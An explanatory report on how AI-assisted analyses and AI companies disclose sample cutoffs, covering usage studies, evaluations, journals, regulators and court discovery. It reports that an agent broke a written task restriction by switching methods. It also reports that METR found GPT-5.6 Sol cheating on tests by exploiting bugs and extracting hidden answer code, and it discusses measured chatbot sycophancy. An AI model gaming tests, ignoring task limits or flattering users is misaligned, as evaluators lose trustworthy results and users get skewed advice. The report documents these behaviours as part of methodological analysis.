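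Reporting how many cutoffs the agent tried is useful when nobody fixed the cutoff in advance, because readers can then correct for multiple tests. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a finding from ten attempts needs a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. This is stricter than necessary for nested thresholds, and it corrects only for chance findings. The count is accurate only if the log includes every attempt.

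### Testing the choice on data the agent has not seen

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* combines a complete log with a holdout, a part of the data that the agent cannot use during its search. The setup has four files. The first contains the instructions, and the second scores each attempt on fixed data. The third is a script with the method the agent is trying to improve, and it is the only file the agent may edit. The fourth logs every attempt, including failures. After the search ends, the researcher scores the chosen script once on the holdout.

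In the test case, the agent had to combine 23 professional forecasters' predictions of euro-area economic growth into a forecast more accurate than their simple average. It searched three times, using data up to 2016. The researcher added the 2017–2025 holdout only after the searches had finished. The table gives the typical forecast error as a fraction of the simple average's error, so lower is better.

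| Search | Attempts | Data used in the search | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 1.17 |

All three methods beat the simple average on the data used to find them, but on the holdout only two did, and the third did worse than the average. The second search appeared to halve the error, but reduced it by about a fifth on the holdout. Neither improvement on the holdout was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 36 quarters, so the evidence that these two methods work is only suggestive.

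Readers can also see from the log how the agent departed from its task. The researcher had asked for a better way to tune one method and had told the agent not to combine it with others, although the instructions also encouraged it to combine earlier near-misses. As improvements became harder to find, the agent switched in the second search to a different method based on ranking the forecasters. It could not change the scoring file undetected, but no similar check enforced the written restriction. A company should therefore set an important cutoff in the search tool rather than rely on a sentence in the prompt.

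The holdout also has weaknesses. The language model may have learned about post-2016 economic events during training, so the later data may not have been entirely new to it. And if a researcher looks at the holdout score and then resumes the search, the holdout becomes ordinary search data.

For the billing question, a holdout would not catch the main error. Suppose the manager splits the customers into two random halves, tries three thresholds on the first half and chooses 0.80 because it gives 45 per cent. The same search on the second half will also give about 45 per cent, because the complaint-like query favours angry messages there too. Holdouts expose results that came from chance, but this result comes from a bias that affects both halves equally. The sample from below the cutoff would reveal that bias.

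### Asking an agent to refute the result

Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first standard" for analyses that agents produce without a new experiment. Before publishing a claim, the researcher would have an agent look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to overturn it. The publication would include the strongest attempt at refutation. Journals would require a package of code that runs, and reviewers could then have their own agents try to break the main claim. Fa and Culjak argue that researchers have always known they should test their claims this way, but preferred to spend the time on the next paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with almost no effort, they reason, it can produce a refutation just as easily.

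Their own small experiment shows why the refutation needs checking too. Two agents analysed the same American health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other was told to find no link. The first reported that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D, a statistically significant difference. The second reported an estimate close to zero.

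The two agents' estimates may be compatible even though their conclusions conflict. The second agent gave its result per single unit of vitamin D. Per 10 units, its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.05 to +0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was less precise, and its result is compatible with the effect it appeared to refute. An agent told to break a finding can often do so by using a smaller sample or a noisier measure.

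The second half of the cancer registry study is the most extensive test of this kind of criticism so far. Liu and colleagues took the 579 findings that their agent had fully reproduced and had agents rerun the analyses, changing one choice at a time. Other agents received the papers and looked for consequential choices in their own way. A language model rated how seriously each alternative would affect the paper's conclusions. At least one alternative was rated high for 55 of the findings (9.5 per cent). For 41 of those 55, only one of the six agent setups had raised the problem.

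A coauthor with medical expertise then examined ten of the highly rated cases. In seven, the alternative only added a modest qualification to the paper's conclusion, and in two, it was probably less defensible than the original choice. The tenth needs more statistical work.

One of the rejected cases involved a cutoff in a study of bone sarcoma. The study used the registry's category for cancers of the bones and joints, and found no significant improvement in mortality in the 2000s or 2010s compared with the 1990s. An agent instead selected patients by tumour site codes, which added 3,974 records, and both improvements became significant. But the added records changed which diseases the sample covered, so the agent's analysis answered a different question.

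Ten cases are too few to estimate how many of the other flags are false alarms, and the reviewer was a member of the team. Including only fully reproduced findings may also have left out the most fragile ones. Still, the results are encouraging for these papers, and none of the 39 comparable reports that the agents wrote from scratch on the same research questions contradicted a paper's central conclusion. This may be because analyzing trends in a cancer registry leaves less room for choice than estimating the effect of immigration on political attitudes.

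For the billing report, a critical agent would probably point out that the share falls to 15 per cent at a threshold of 0.60. Someone who reads a sample of the 4,000 messages can reject that objection, because more than half of them are not about billing. The objection that the query is worded like a complaint is harder to dismiss, but the agent can test it by repeating the search with neutral wording.

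## What AI companies and evaluators disclose about their own samples

AI companies produce many of their usage figures much as the billing agent did its percentage. A language model reads conversations from the company's archive, picks out those on a topic and labels them. Outsiders can't see the conversations, so they must judge the figures from what the company discloses about the sample. Most company usage reports start from a random sample instead of a search, so they have no similarity threshold or top-k. A filter then narrows the sample, usually with a written definition as the cutoff.

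### From a million conversations to 37,657

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures how often the company's chatbot is sycophantic when people ask it what to do, for example by agreeing that a partner is in the wrong after hearing only one side. The table shows how the sample narrows to the sycophantic conversations about relationships. The last two counts are calculated from published percentages.

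| Step | Conversations left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from claude.ai, March and April 2026 | 1,000,000 | |
| Filter for unique users | about 639,000 | 64% |
| Classifier identifies personal guidance | 37,657 | 5.9% |
| Classifier assigns the topic "relationships" | about 4,500 | 12% |
| Classifier finds sycophancy | about 1,130 | 25% |

Across all nine topics, the classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of guidance conversations. The rate was highest for spirituality, at 38 per cent.

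Anthropic describes the guidance share as roughly 6 per cent of a random sample of 1 million conversations, but the 37,657 guidance conversations are 3.8 per cent of a million. They are about 6 per cent of the 639,000 conversations that remained after the unique-user filter. That filter probably kept one conversation per person, in which case a programmer with 50 conversations counts as much as someone who asked a single question about a divorce. This is a reasonable way to describe users, but the share of all conversations could be quite different. Readers can spot the change of denominator because Anthropic publishes all three counts.

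Other percentages in the post are harder to reconcile. Users pushed back against Claude in 21 per cent of relationship conversations and in an average of 15 per cent across the other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without. These figures imply an overall rate of about 10.4 per cent, or about 9.9 at the lowest after allowing for rounding, but the published rate is 9. Anthropic may have averaged the other topics without weighting them by size, and a table of counts would show whether it did.

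### What the guidance filter does to the sycophancy rate

The classifier accepted conversations in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives, and rejected requests for facts or general opinions. The 9 per cent applies only to the conversations it accepted. If Claude had never been sycophantic in the other 601,000, the rate across all 639,000 would be about 0.5 per cent.

A looser definition would give a different rate without any change in Claude's behaviour. If the classifier had also accepted enough factual questions to double the cohort, and Claude had been sycophantic in 1 per cent of them, the overall rate would have been 5 per cent instead of 9. But the definition also excludes people who state a belief without asking for advice, such as someone who writes that her colleagues are jealous of her. Including them might raise the rate, because the AI Security Institute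 found more sycophancy in response to statements than to questions.

The filter also affects the comparison between topics, because it probably removes a larger share of health conversations, where many people want facts, than of relationship conversations. A conversation about leaving a marriage for religious reasons could count under relationships or spirituality, and the classifier assigns it to whichever topic is more prominent.

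If the classifier wrongly accepted 1 per cent of the other conversations, about 6,000 would enter the cohort and make up 16 per cent of it. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the automated grader and checked a small subset of its verdicts by hand, but the post's main text gives no error rate. The checkers could read only conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, and those users are presumably more pleased or annoyed than most.

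Two months later, Anthropic (2026) published the June edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude. A different classifier found that guidance was the main output in 11 per cent of conversations, and more than 80 per cent of those were personal. By this measure, personal guidance accounts for about 9 per cent of conversations or more, compared with 6 per cent by the earlier one. The samples cover different periods and products, and the new classifier categorised conversations by what Claude produced instead of what the user asked. Both figures could be correct, but readers need to know how each was defined to interpret them.

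People who repeat such a figure can easily leave out its definition. Anthropic's 25 per cent sycophancy rate applies to about 4,500 conversations about relationships, but the headline of *Anthropic Analyzed 1M Claude Chats*, an article on a productivity website, adds that 25 per cent "were sycophantic". Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted Anthropic's three sycophancy rates accurately on his blog, but the quotation refers to "these situations" and leaves out the earlier sentence that says which ones. Anthropic could have made such omissions less likely by writing "9 per cent of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance" wherever the figure appeared.

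Anthropic tested newer models on a second cohort. It selected relationship conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic and had each model continue them. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic explains that these cases were deliberately hard, so readers can't compare the rates with the 25 per cent. If some of the selected conversations were with Opus 4.6, the test also favoured Opus 4.7, because the cohort included known failures of the older model but none of the newer one.

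### How a week's sample can mislead

Earlier editions of the Economic Index each used a seven-day sample. The sample for the March edition ran from 5 to 12 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) notes that this period coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. A new model may attract unusual use in its first week, when enthusiasts try it out.

For the June edition, Anthropic sampled conversations every day, and the results show how much the choice of week can matter. On 14 and 15 April, just before the US tax deadline, tax questions were about eight times as common as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample containing those two days and five average ones would triple the apparent share of tax questions. Any full week includes a weekend, so a weekly sample captures the rise in personal use from about 35 per cent on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, but it can't average out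 the effects of deadlines and product releases. However, part of any change since earlier editions may come from the new sampling method.

The June edition also links survey answers to people's use of Claude. Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per respondent from mid-May to early June and dropped anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people. Respondents who delegated the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay and job prospects.

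The five-session minimum is defensible, because a share calculated from two sessions can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. But it also excludes people who tried Claude a couple of times and gave up, and their expectations may well be gloomier. Anthropic explains the minimum and acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative. It also found that the results barely changed when it adjusted for how long people had used Claude, but that adjustment can't account for what the excluded people thought. Repeating the analysis with minimums of two and ten sessions would show whether the cutoff matters.

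### OpenAI's prompts, exclusions and units

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) disclose more about their classifiers in *How People Use ChatGPT* than Anthropic does in the main text of its two reports. They drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from ChatGPT's consumer plans and classified one message from each. The paper prints most of the prompts in full. To identify work, for example, the model had to judge whether the last message seems "likely to be related to doing some work/employment", and the prompt includes a sample request to rewrite a complaint to human resources. The paper also reports that the model received up to ten earlier messages as context and that the software cut each message off at 5,000 characters.

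To validate the prompts, Chatterji and colleagues compared the model's labels with human labels on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. They also released the model's labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, so outsiders can run the same prompts on the same messages and compare results. This comparison tests the classifiers but not the ChatGPT sample, and the classifiers may perform differently on ChatGPT's own users.

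"How People Use ChatGPT" lists five restrictions on its sample. One limits the dates, and the others exclude users who opted out of sharing messages for model training, users who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations and closed accounts, and people who were not logged in. The list does not include how many messages each restriction removed. People who use ChatGPT for confidential work may be more likely to opt out, which would make the finding that 73 per cent of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work too high. The stated end dates also differ slightly, as the restriction allows messages up to July 2025 but a footnote gives the exact end as 26 June.

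Different filters also make companies' figures harder to compare. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages were about programming, compared with 33 per cent of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier Anthropic study. They attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to Anthropic's filter, which kept only conversations that might involve an occupational task. Their figures suggest that the filter explains only part of the gap. Among work-related ChatGPT messages, "technical help", which includes programming, mathematics and data analysis, fell from 18 per cent in July 2024 to just over 10 per cent a year later. Programming is only part of that category, so its share must have been well below 33 per cent.

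OpenAI now updates these statistics regularly under the name Signals. The October 2026 update of *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September. OpenAI warns that the figures probably understate business and technical use because they leave out enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex. If programmers move from ChatGPT to Codex, the share of programming in this sample will fall even if they ask for more code.

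OpenAI also changed the sampling unit. According to a copy of an earlier version of its *Download data and methodology*, Signals samples messages directly, whereas the original study sampled conversations and then took one message from each. OpenAI states that this altered some of the reported shares. For example, if 90 conversations about recipes had two messages each and ten role-playing conversations had 20 each, role-play would account for 10 per cent of the conversations but 53 per cent of the messages (200 of 380). A reader who compared the study with Signals without knowing about the switch could mistake the resulting difference in shares for a change in behaviour.

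In a report on how ChatGPT adoption has expanded, OpenAI states that users sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up. According to the note beneath the chart, the sample was 0.1 per cent of users with accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, with activity through 31 May. These dates show that the six-month figure can describe only people who joined in roughly the first seven weeks of the 28-week window, because anyone who joined after the end of November had not reached six months by 31 May.

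### One evaluation, three exclusion rules

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides the clearest example of a disputed exclusion. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

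METR reported the result under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the cheating runs count as failures, 67 per cent (four of six) if they are excluded, and 80 per cent if they count as successes. METR's estimates differ by more than these rates because a time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, and discarding the cheating runs left several informative long tasks with no data. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between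 a few minutes and a day. METR's two higher estimates are therefore extrapolations well beyond the length of the longest task.

Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures assumes that it couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, so this may understate the model's ability. Discarding them assumes that the model would have done about as well on those runs as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. Counting them as successes measures whether the model can get the scoring program to accept its answer, honestly or not.

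METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. A reader shown only the 11.3-hour figure and a note that METR counted cheating as failure would know the full rule, but not that a different rule could raise the estimate more than twentyfold. The post still omits the number of cheating runs and the results for each task, so outsiders can't try a fourth rule, such as discarding only the ambiguous cases. They also can't tell how many cheating runs METR missed, each of which may have counted as a success.

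METR also disclosed that a confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to review and approve the post. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The reports side by side

The table compares the five cases using the main fields of a cutoff statement.

| | Anthropic, guidance | Anthropic, Economic Index | Chatterji and colleagues | OpenAI, Signals | METR |
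|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Conversations on claude.ai | Claude conversations, plus a survey | Messages on ChatGPT consumer plans | Messages on individual ChatGPT plans | Runs on a suite of software tasks |
| Date window | March and April 2026 | Includes April and May 2026 | 15 May 2024 to 26 June 2025 | July 2024 to September 2026 | No dates for the runs |
| Sampling rule | 1 million at random, then unique users | A slice of every day's conversations | One message from each of 1.1 million conversations | 100,000 messages a month in the first version | Tasks in the suite |
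| Filter and prompt | Definition and criteria in the main text | Categories in the main text | Most prompts printed | Prompts printed in the first version | Definition of cheating, with examples |
| Exclusions | Factual and general questions | Survey respondents with under five sessions | Five restrictions, without counts | Enterprise and Codex use, among others | Three treatments, with a result for each |
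| Minimum group size | None in the main text | Small occupations merged, no number in the main text | 100 users for employment data | Countries with too little data omitted | Not applicable |
| Human validation | Small subset of feedback conversations | None in the main text | Labels on WildChat | Labels on WildChat | No error rate for detecting cheating |
| What outsiders can do | Apply the definition to public conversations | Reanalyse published aggregates | Rerun the prompts on WildChat | Reanalyse the downloads and rerun the prompts | Compare the three results |

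OpenAI's two publications are the most useful for checking a classifier, but only METR reports its main result under each way of handling the disputed records. Among the usage reports, Chatterji and colleagues come closest to doing this, stating that their results were qualitatively similar when the prompt also allowed the answer "uncertain". Nobody can rerun any of the four usage analyses on the original records.

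### What privacy rules out and what it leaves open

Companies have good reasons to withhold users' conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the harms the company wants to prevent, such as someone linking a named person to a conversation about bankruptcy. Even with names removed, a person's job, town and illness together may identify them.

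Small groups cause a similar problem. In the ChatGPT study, if only 99 users in the employment data had been anaesthesiologists, the researchers would have seen them as part of a suppressed or broader category. Readers can sometimes work out a hidden count from the other figures. In Anthropic's example, 70 per cent of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 per cent medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration.

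OpenAI also adds random noise to its Signals counts to limit how much any single message can affect what it publishes, a method called differential privacy. The README for the first version sets the main privacy parameter, ε, at 2, which means that adding or removing one message can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e², about 7.4, apart from a very small allowance. At 75 billion messages a month, the README's formula gives noise with a standard deviation of less than 25 messages per count, and a further adjustment reduces it. Out of 100,000 sampled messages, that is under 0.03 percentage points, which is too little to matter for a global share, but it could be a serious error in a group of 50 messages.

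The privacy case for withholding the settings is much weaker. When Anthropic assesses whether someone could identify its users, it assumes that the attacker already knows the study's questions, inclusion criteria, products sampled, number of conversations and length of the window, as well as essentially the same prompts that its software uses. It states that it treats no part of the method or a study's configuration as secret. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from one set of results and failed, although they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

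Those results came from a pilot in which Anthropic ran studies for researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, each on about 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the researchers' questions about every conversation, and the software grouped similar answers into clusters, dropping any below a minimum size that Anthropic does not disclose. Anthropic does disclose that its staff then redacted or removed between 3.0 and 4.3 per cent of the conversations behind the open-ended results. They also removed all of Oxford's results for one question because they strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had made the descriptions misleading. Anthropic published the outputs the researchers received, so outsiders can reanalyse the clusters but not regroup the conversations.

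The pilot's guidance also shows why companies should publish their prompts. If a question asks Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to include an option such as "nothing notable". Readers who see only that "a classifier identified problems" can't tell whether the prompt offered that option.

Without releasing any conversations, companies could also report how their figures change under other definitions. For the sycophancy study, Anthropic could run a stricter and a looser definition of guidance on the same 639,000 conversations and have a second model grade a sample. It could then publish the resulting percentages and error rates. To estimate how many guidance conversations the classifier missed, it could also have the second model grade a random sample of the 601,000 that the classifier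 rejected.

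## Who can require disclosure and how it is enforced

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves how much to disclose about the samples behind their usage figures. For some other analyses, an outside body can require disclosure, but usually only from people who need something from that body, such as publication, a drug licence or a court ruling. The table shows who can require disclosure and what each requirement covers.

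| Who sets the rule | What it covers about the sample | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals and conferences | Reporting checklists cover selection. AI declarations mostly cover the tool and the task | Editors and referees, seldom with the data | Rejection, correction or retraction |
| Medicines regulators | Selection criteria and the reasons for them, in a protocol written in advance | The agency's own reviewers | The agency disregards the study or refuses approval |
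| US courts | Whatever the parties agreed or the judge ordered | The opposing party | An order to search again, or a penalty |
| AAPOR, the American pollsters' association | Rules for including and excluding content, and any use of AI in selecting it | The association, after a complaint | A public finding against the researcher |
| The company that runs or buys the analysis | Whatever its contracts and internal rules specify | Managers, auditors or software | A rejected report or a withheld payment |

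### What journals check

Medical journals often ask authors to complete a reporting checklist such as STROBE or RECORD, and some also require code and data. These rules cover sample cutoffs, but many papers do not fully comply. For example, only about half of the medical studies that Wang and colleagues graded included an attrition table, though some of the journals may not have required one.

A referee who has only the manuscript can tell when a cutoff is missing, but not when a stated cutoff is wrong. A few journals check more than the manuscript. At the American Economic Association, for example, a data editor's team runs authors' code before publication. This confirms that the code produces the published number, but it doesn't show whether the authors tried other cutoffs first.

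### Why an AI declaration says little about the sample

Many journals now also ask authors to declare whether they used AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without requiring disclosure, and the rest had no identifiable policy. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

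The manager's billing report could satisfy such a rule with one sentence: "We used Model M to search and label customer messages, and we take full responsibility for the results." That sentence names the software but omits the query, the threshold and the number of messages, so it would be equally true of the searches that gave 45, 30 and 15 per cent.

*Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a report of a discussion among journal editors, describes a stricter policy that requires authors to give the tool's version and developer, the date and purpose of its use, and the affected content. An author could provide all of this without mentioning a cutoff.

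*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had an AI disclosure policy. Many of them adopted the policy of one of four professional societies, none of which specifies what details a disclosure should contain. In papers for two of the conferences, authors mostly disclosed help with prose. At ICLR 2026, 96.5 per cent of the disclosures mentioned editing the paper, 16.1 per cent mentioned writing or editing code, and 2.1 per cent mentioned generating synthetic data.

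Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Cleaning and reformatting a dataset scored 3.24, and finding relevant literature scored 2.46. An agent can determine the sample during either task, by dropping rows with a missing date or by choosing which papers enter a review. Under Mohapatra and Pruthi's proposed categories, disclosure would be recommended for cleaning and reformatting a dataset and optional for finding literature.

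The ratings rose by about half a point when the question specified that the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, as many agents do. The respondents were volunteers from one field, so their ratings may not represent researchers in general.

### How many authors comply

Measured compliance with AI declarations ranges from 0.1 to 64 per cent, depending largely on whom researchers asked and where they looked. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. They estimated that the share of AI-written content in that quarter was about 40 times the disclosure rate.

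These figures probably understate disclosure, because He and Bu counted statements in the methods and acknowledgments sections, while many journals ask for a statement just before the references. The estimate of AI content is based on statistical patterns in the text, which can't be used to distinguish permitted polishing from drafting entire texts.

Journal policies had little visible effect. AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. About two-thirds of the disclosing papers came from journals with a policy, but 70 per cent of the journals in the study had one. The comparison is rough because some journals publish far more papers than others. Disclosure increased over time, but *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that He and Bu's analysis does not show that the policies caused the increase.

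A direct request for disclosure seems to work better than a policy on a website. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) searched engineering articles for AI declarations anywhere outside the reference list and found them in 1.1 per cent of articles from 2024 and 3.7 per cent of those from 2025. The declarations were concentrated at Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate AI declaration in the manuscript. The study therefore concludes that the figures largely reflect where authors are asked to declare.

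Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures of AI use in 64 per cent of the ICLR 2026 submissions and 40 per cent of the accepted EMNLP 2025 papers they examined. ICLR encouraged authors to disclose in a separate section of the manuscript, while EMNLP also accepted an answer in a submission form. Computer scientists are probably heavier users of AI than other authors and more willing to admit it, so the request alone can't explain the gap between these rates and He and Bu's. These studies did not measure how many authors disclosed a sample cutoff.

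### What medicines regulators expect

Drug companies submit studies based on patient records to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is better equipped to scrutinize them than most readers of research are. In its 2024 guidance on health records and insurance claims, the FDA asks companies to define the study population in a protocol and to justify the codes or algorithms that identify patients. If AI extracts information from free text, the protocol should also give the algorithm's parameters and validation results. Those parameters would presumably include a similarity threshold.

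Separate FDA guidance from 2023 asks companies to finalise the protocol before they examine outcomes. It also recommends an audit trail of data access and analyses, which would show whether anyone had tried other cutoffs. The guidance isn't legally binding, but the FDA can decline to rely on a study if it can't assess how the company chose the sample.

A draft from January 2025 covers evidence produced with AI more generally and proposes checks in proportion to the risk. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model's output and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A model that selects every patient in the main study of a drug's safety would therefore need more validation than one that suggests records for a person to review.

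When regulators in the European Union order a safety study of an approved drug, legislation prescribes what the company must include in the protocol and report, including the selection criteria and the reasons for them. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews the protocol, and the European Commission can fine companies that neglect their safety obligations. The EMA's 2024 paper on AI makes companies responsible for showing that their algorithms and data are fit for purpose.

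### What happened when plaintiffs asked a court for the error rates

Lawyers have argued over search cutoffs for more than a decade. Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A large company may hold millions of emails, so its lawyers often search by keyword and then use software to score or label the results for relevance. Lawyers call the second step technology-assisted review (TAR). The company hands over the documents that pass both steps, after removing confidential legal advice, and the opposing side never sees the rest.

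In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers to LinkedIn's Premium service accuse the company of monopolising professional networking and overcharging them. In May 2026, LinkedIn gave them the 25 search strings it planned to run on its employees' files. It also disclosed that Relativity aiR, a tool that uses a language model, would review the documents that matched. When the plaintiffs asked for details, LinkedIn explained that the tool would classify the documents by relevance and that people would check samples from each category. The tool had 204,444 documents to review, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

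The plaintiffs asked the court to stop LinkedIn from filtering by keyword first, to make it run the tool on all the files of 19 employees, and to make it disclose error estimates and the number of human checkers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in an order signed on 30 June 2026. The plaintiffs had not challenged the use of generative AI for the final decision on relevance, but DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a federal court to accept that use.

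Beeler allowed the keyword filter because the plaintiffs had objected to filtering in general and had not shown that any of the 25 strings was too narrow. Running the tool on everything would also have been expensive, since two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes. She ordered both sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if they could not agree. The decision doesn't settle the matter for other courts. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer* (2023) lists earlier cases that allowed a keyword filter before TAR and others that did not.

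Beeler refused to order the error estimates for two reasons. First, an earlier order in the case required the parties to disclose only that they intended to use TAR, and LinkedIn had done more. Second, the plaintiffs were asking for "discovery on discovery", meaning evidence about how the other side searched. Courts grant this only when the party asking can show a specific deficiency (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*). The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents, which Beeler did not consider enough.

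The plaintiffs can't estimate what the search missed, because only LinkedIn holds the documents needed to do so. They may still find evidence of gaps, such as a missing reply in an email thread or a document, obtained elsewhere, that LinkedIn should have produced. *Discovery Deficiencies Lead to Search Term Disclosure* (Boehning and Toal, 2025) discusses a case in which gaps in the defendants' production led to disclosure of their search terms. Another California court ordered a party to disclose its search terms but did not impose a joint procedure for validating the results, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Themes and Actionable Insights from Recent eDiscovery Case Law* (2025). That party still had to be ready to defend its methods with measures such as recall.

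Unlike the LinkedIn plaintiffs, the board in the billing example can order a sample of the rejected messages without first proving that the search missed something.

### What two parties agreed without a fight

A week after Beeler signed her order, another magistrate judge in the same district, Robert Illman, approved much more demanding rules that the parties in *James v. Cerebras* had agreed to in advance. The parties in *Schulte* had settled their rules in 2023 and never amended them to deal with generative AI. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) compares the two cases and concludes that a party who wants to see how an opponent uses AI should negotiate for that right at the start.

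Under the Cerebras agreement, the parties disclose their prompts and validation results. If a party filters by keyword before using AI, it must also disclose that, compare the number of documents found with and without the filter, and let the other side sample what the filter excluded. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) adds that the order requires logs of how each party revised its prompts. The order also sets a maximum elusion rate of 3 per cent, which the parties test by sampling at a 95 per cent confidence level.

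The elusion rate is the share of rejected documents that should have been included:

elusion = relevant records rejected / all records rejected

A 3 per cent limit on the elusion rate can be very easy to meet when relevant records are rare. The billing archive contains 100,000 messages, of which 2,000 are about billing. At a threshold of 0.80, the search rejects 99,600 messages, including 1,600 about billing, so its elusion rate is 1.6 per cent even though its recall is only 20 per cent. A search that returned nothing would also pass, with an elusion rate of 2 per cent.

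The elusion rate is useful only alongside the number of relevant records found, because a checker needs both to estimate recall. Sidley reports that the parties in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 case in the same district, disagreed over whether to judge a search by recall or by elusion, and over the statistical confidence required of the sampling. The plaintiffs proposed 98 per cent, plus or minus 2, and the defendants 95 per cent, plus or minus 5. A company that writes a validation rule for its own agents should specify recall, although measuring it may mean reading several hundred rejected records.

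In federal cases, a lawyer must sign each discovery response to certify that it was made after a reasonable inquiry, and a judge can penalise a lawyer who certifies without one. When a model decides which documents are relevant, that inquiry depends largely on the prompts, samples and validation records, so lawyers have reason to keep them even when nobody can demand to see them.

### The pollsters' code

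*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), which members amended in June, comes closest among professional rules to requiring a cutoff statement. It covers surveys and content analysis, in which researchers study material such as social media posts. Researchers must disclose the "criteria or decision rules used to include or exclude elements of content", the source of the data, the dates it covers, and whether they used AI to select, code or analyse it. If they used software or AI for the coding, they must name it and give its parameters or decision rules.

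The 2026 code also requires researchers to describe each task that AI performed in collecting or processing data, and how people validated the output. Researchers who don't know these details have to say so. The duty applies whether they release results to a client or to the public. If an AAPOR member had prepared the billing report as research into customers' attitudes, the manager should have received the selection rule along with the percentage.

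Most items are due immediately, but researchers have 30 days after a request to supply others, including the size of each subgroup and the specifications of any statistical model. This keeps the first report short without letting the author withhold the details. However, the code does not explicitly require the snapshot, the other cutoffs tried, or who set each value and when, which a full cutoff statement would include.

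AAPOR expects to change the rules more often. It will stop reviewing the code on a fixed five-year cycle, according to its summary of the revisions (AAPOR, 2026). The AAPOR task force report *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* also describes work on a tool to help researchers write their disclosures (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026).

AAPOR doesn't license researchers, so it can't stop anyone from working. Its main sanction is to publicize violations. In 2009 it announced that the leader of a survey of deaths in Iraq had violated its code by refusing to release basic information about his methods. A public finding may worry a polling firm that depends on its reputation, but it would have little effect on a company that has never heard of AAPOR and uses an agent to analyse its own messages.

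ESOMAR, an international market research association, has a more general code, written with the International Chamber of Commerce. It requires researchers who publish findings to give the public enough information to judge the quality of the data and the conclusions. ESOMAR also publishes 20 questions that buyers can ask sellers of AI-based research services. A buyer can add a question about sample cutoffs and make the answer part of the contract.

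### Contracts and defaults in the software

Outside bodies are unlikely to inspect a percentage that a manager requests from an agent in a chat window. The manager's company can set its own disclosure rule before anyone has a result to defend, as the Cerebras parties did. When the company buys a search tool, it can require the supplier to return every setting with the results, including defaults, to give notice before replacing the embedding model, and to let the company sample the rejected records. The company can withhold payment if the supplier breaks these terms.

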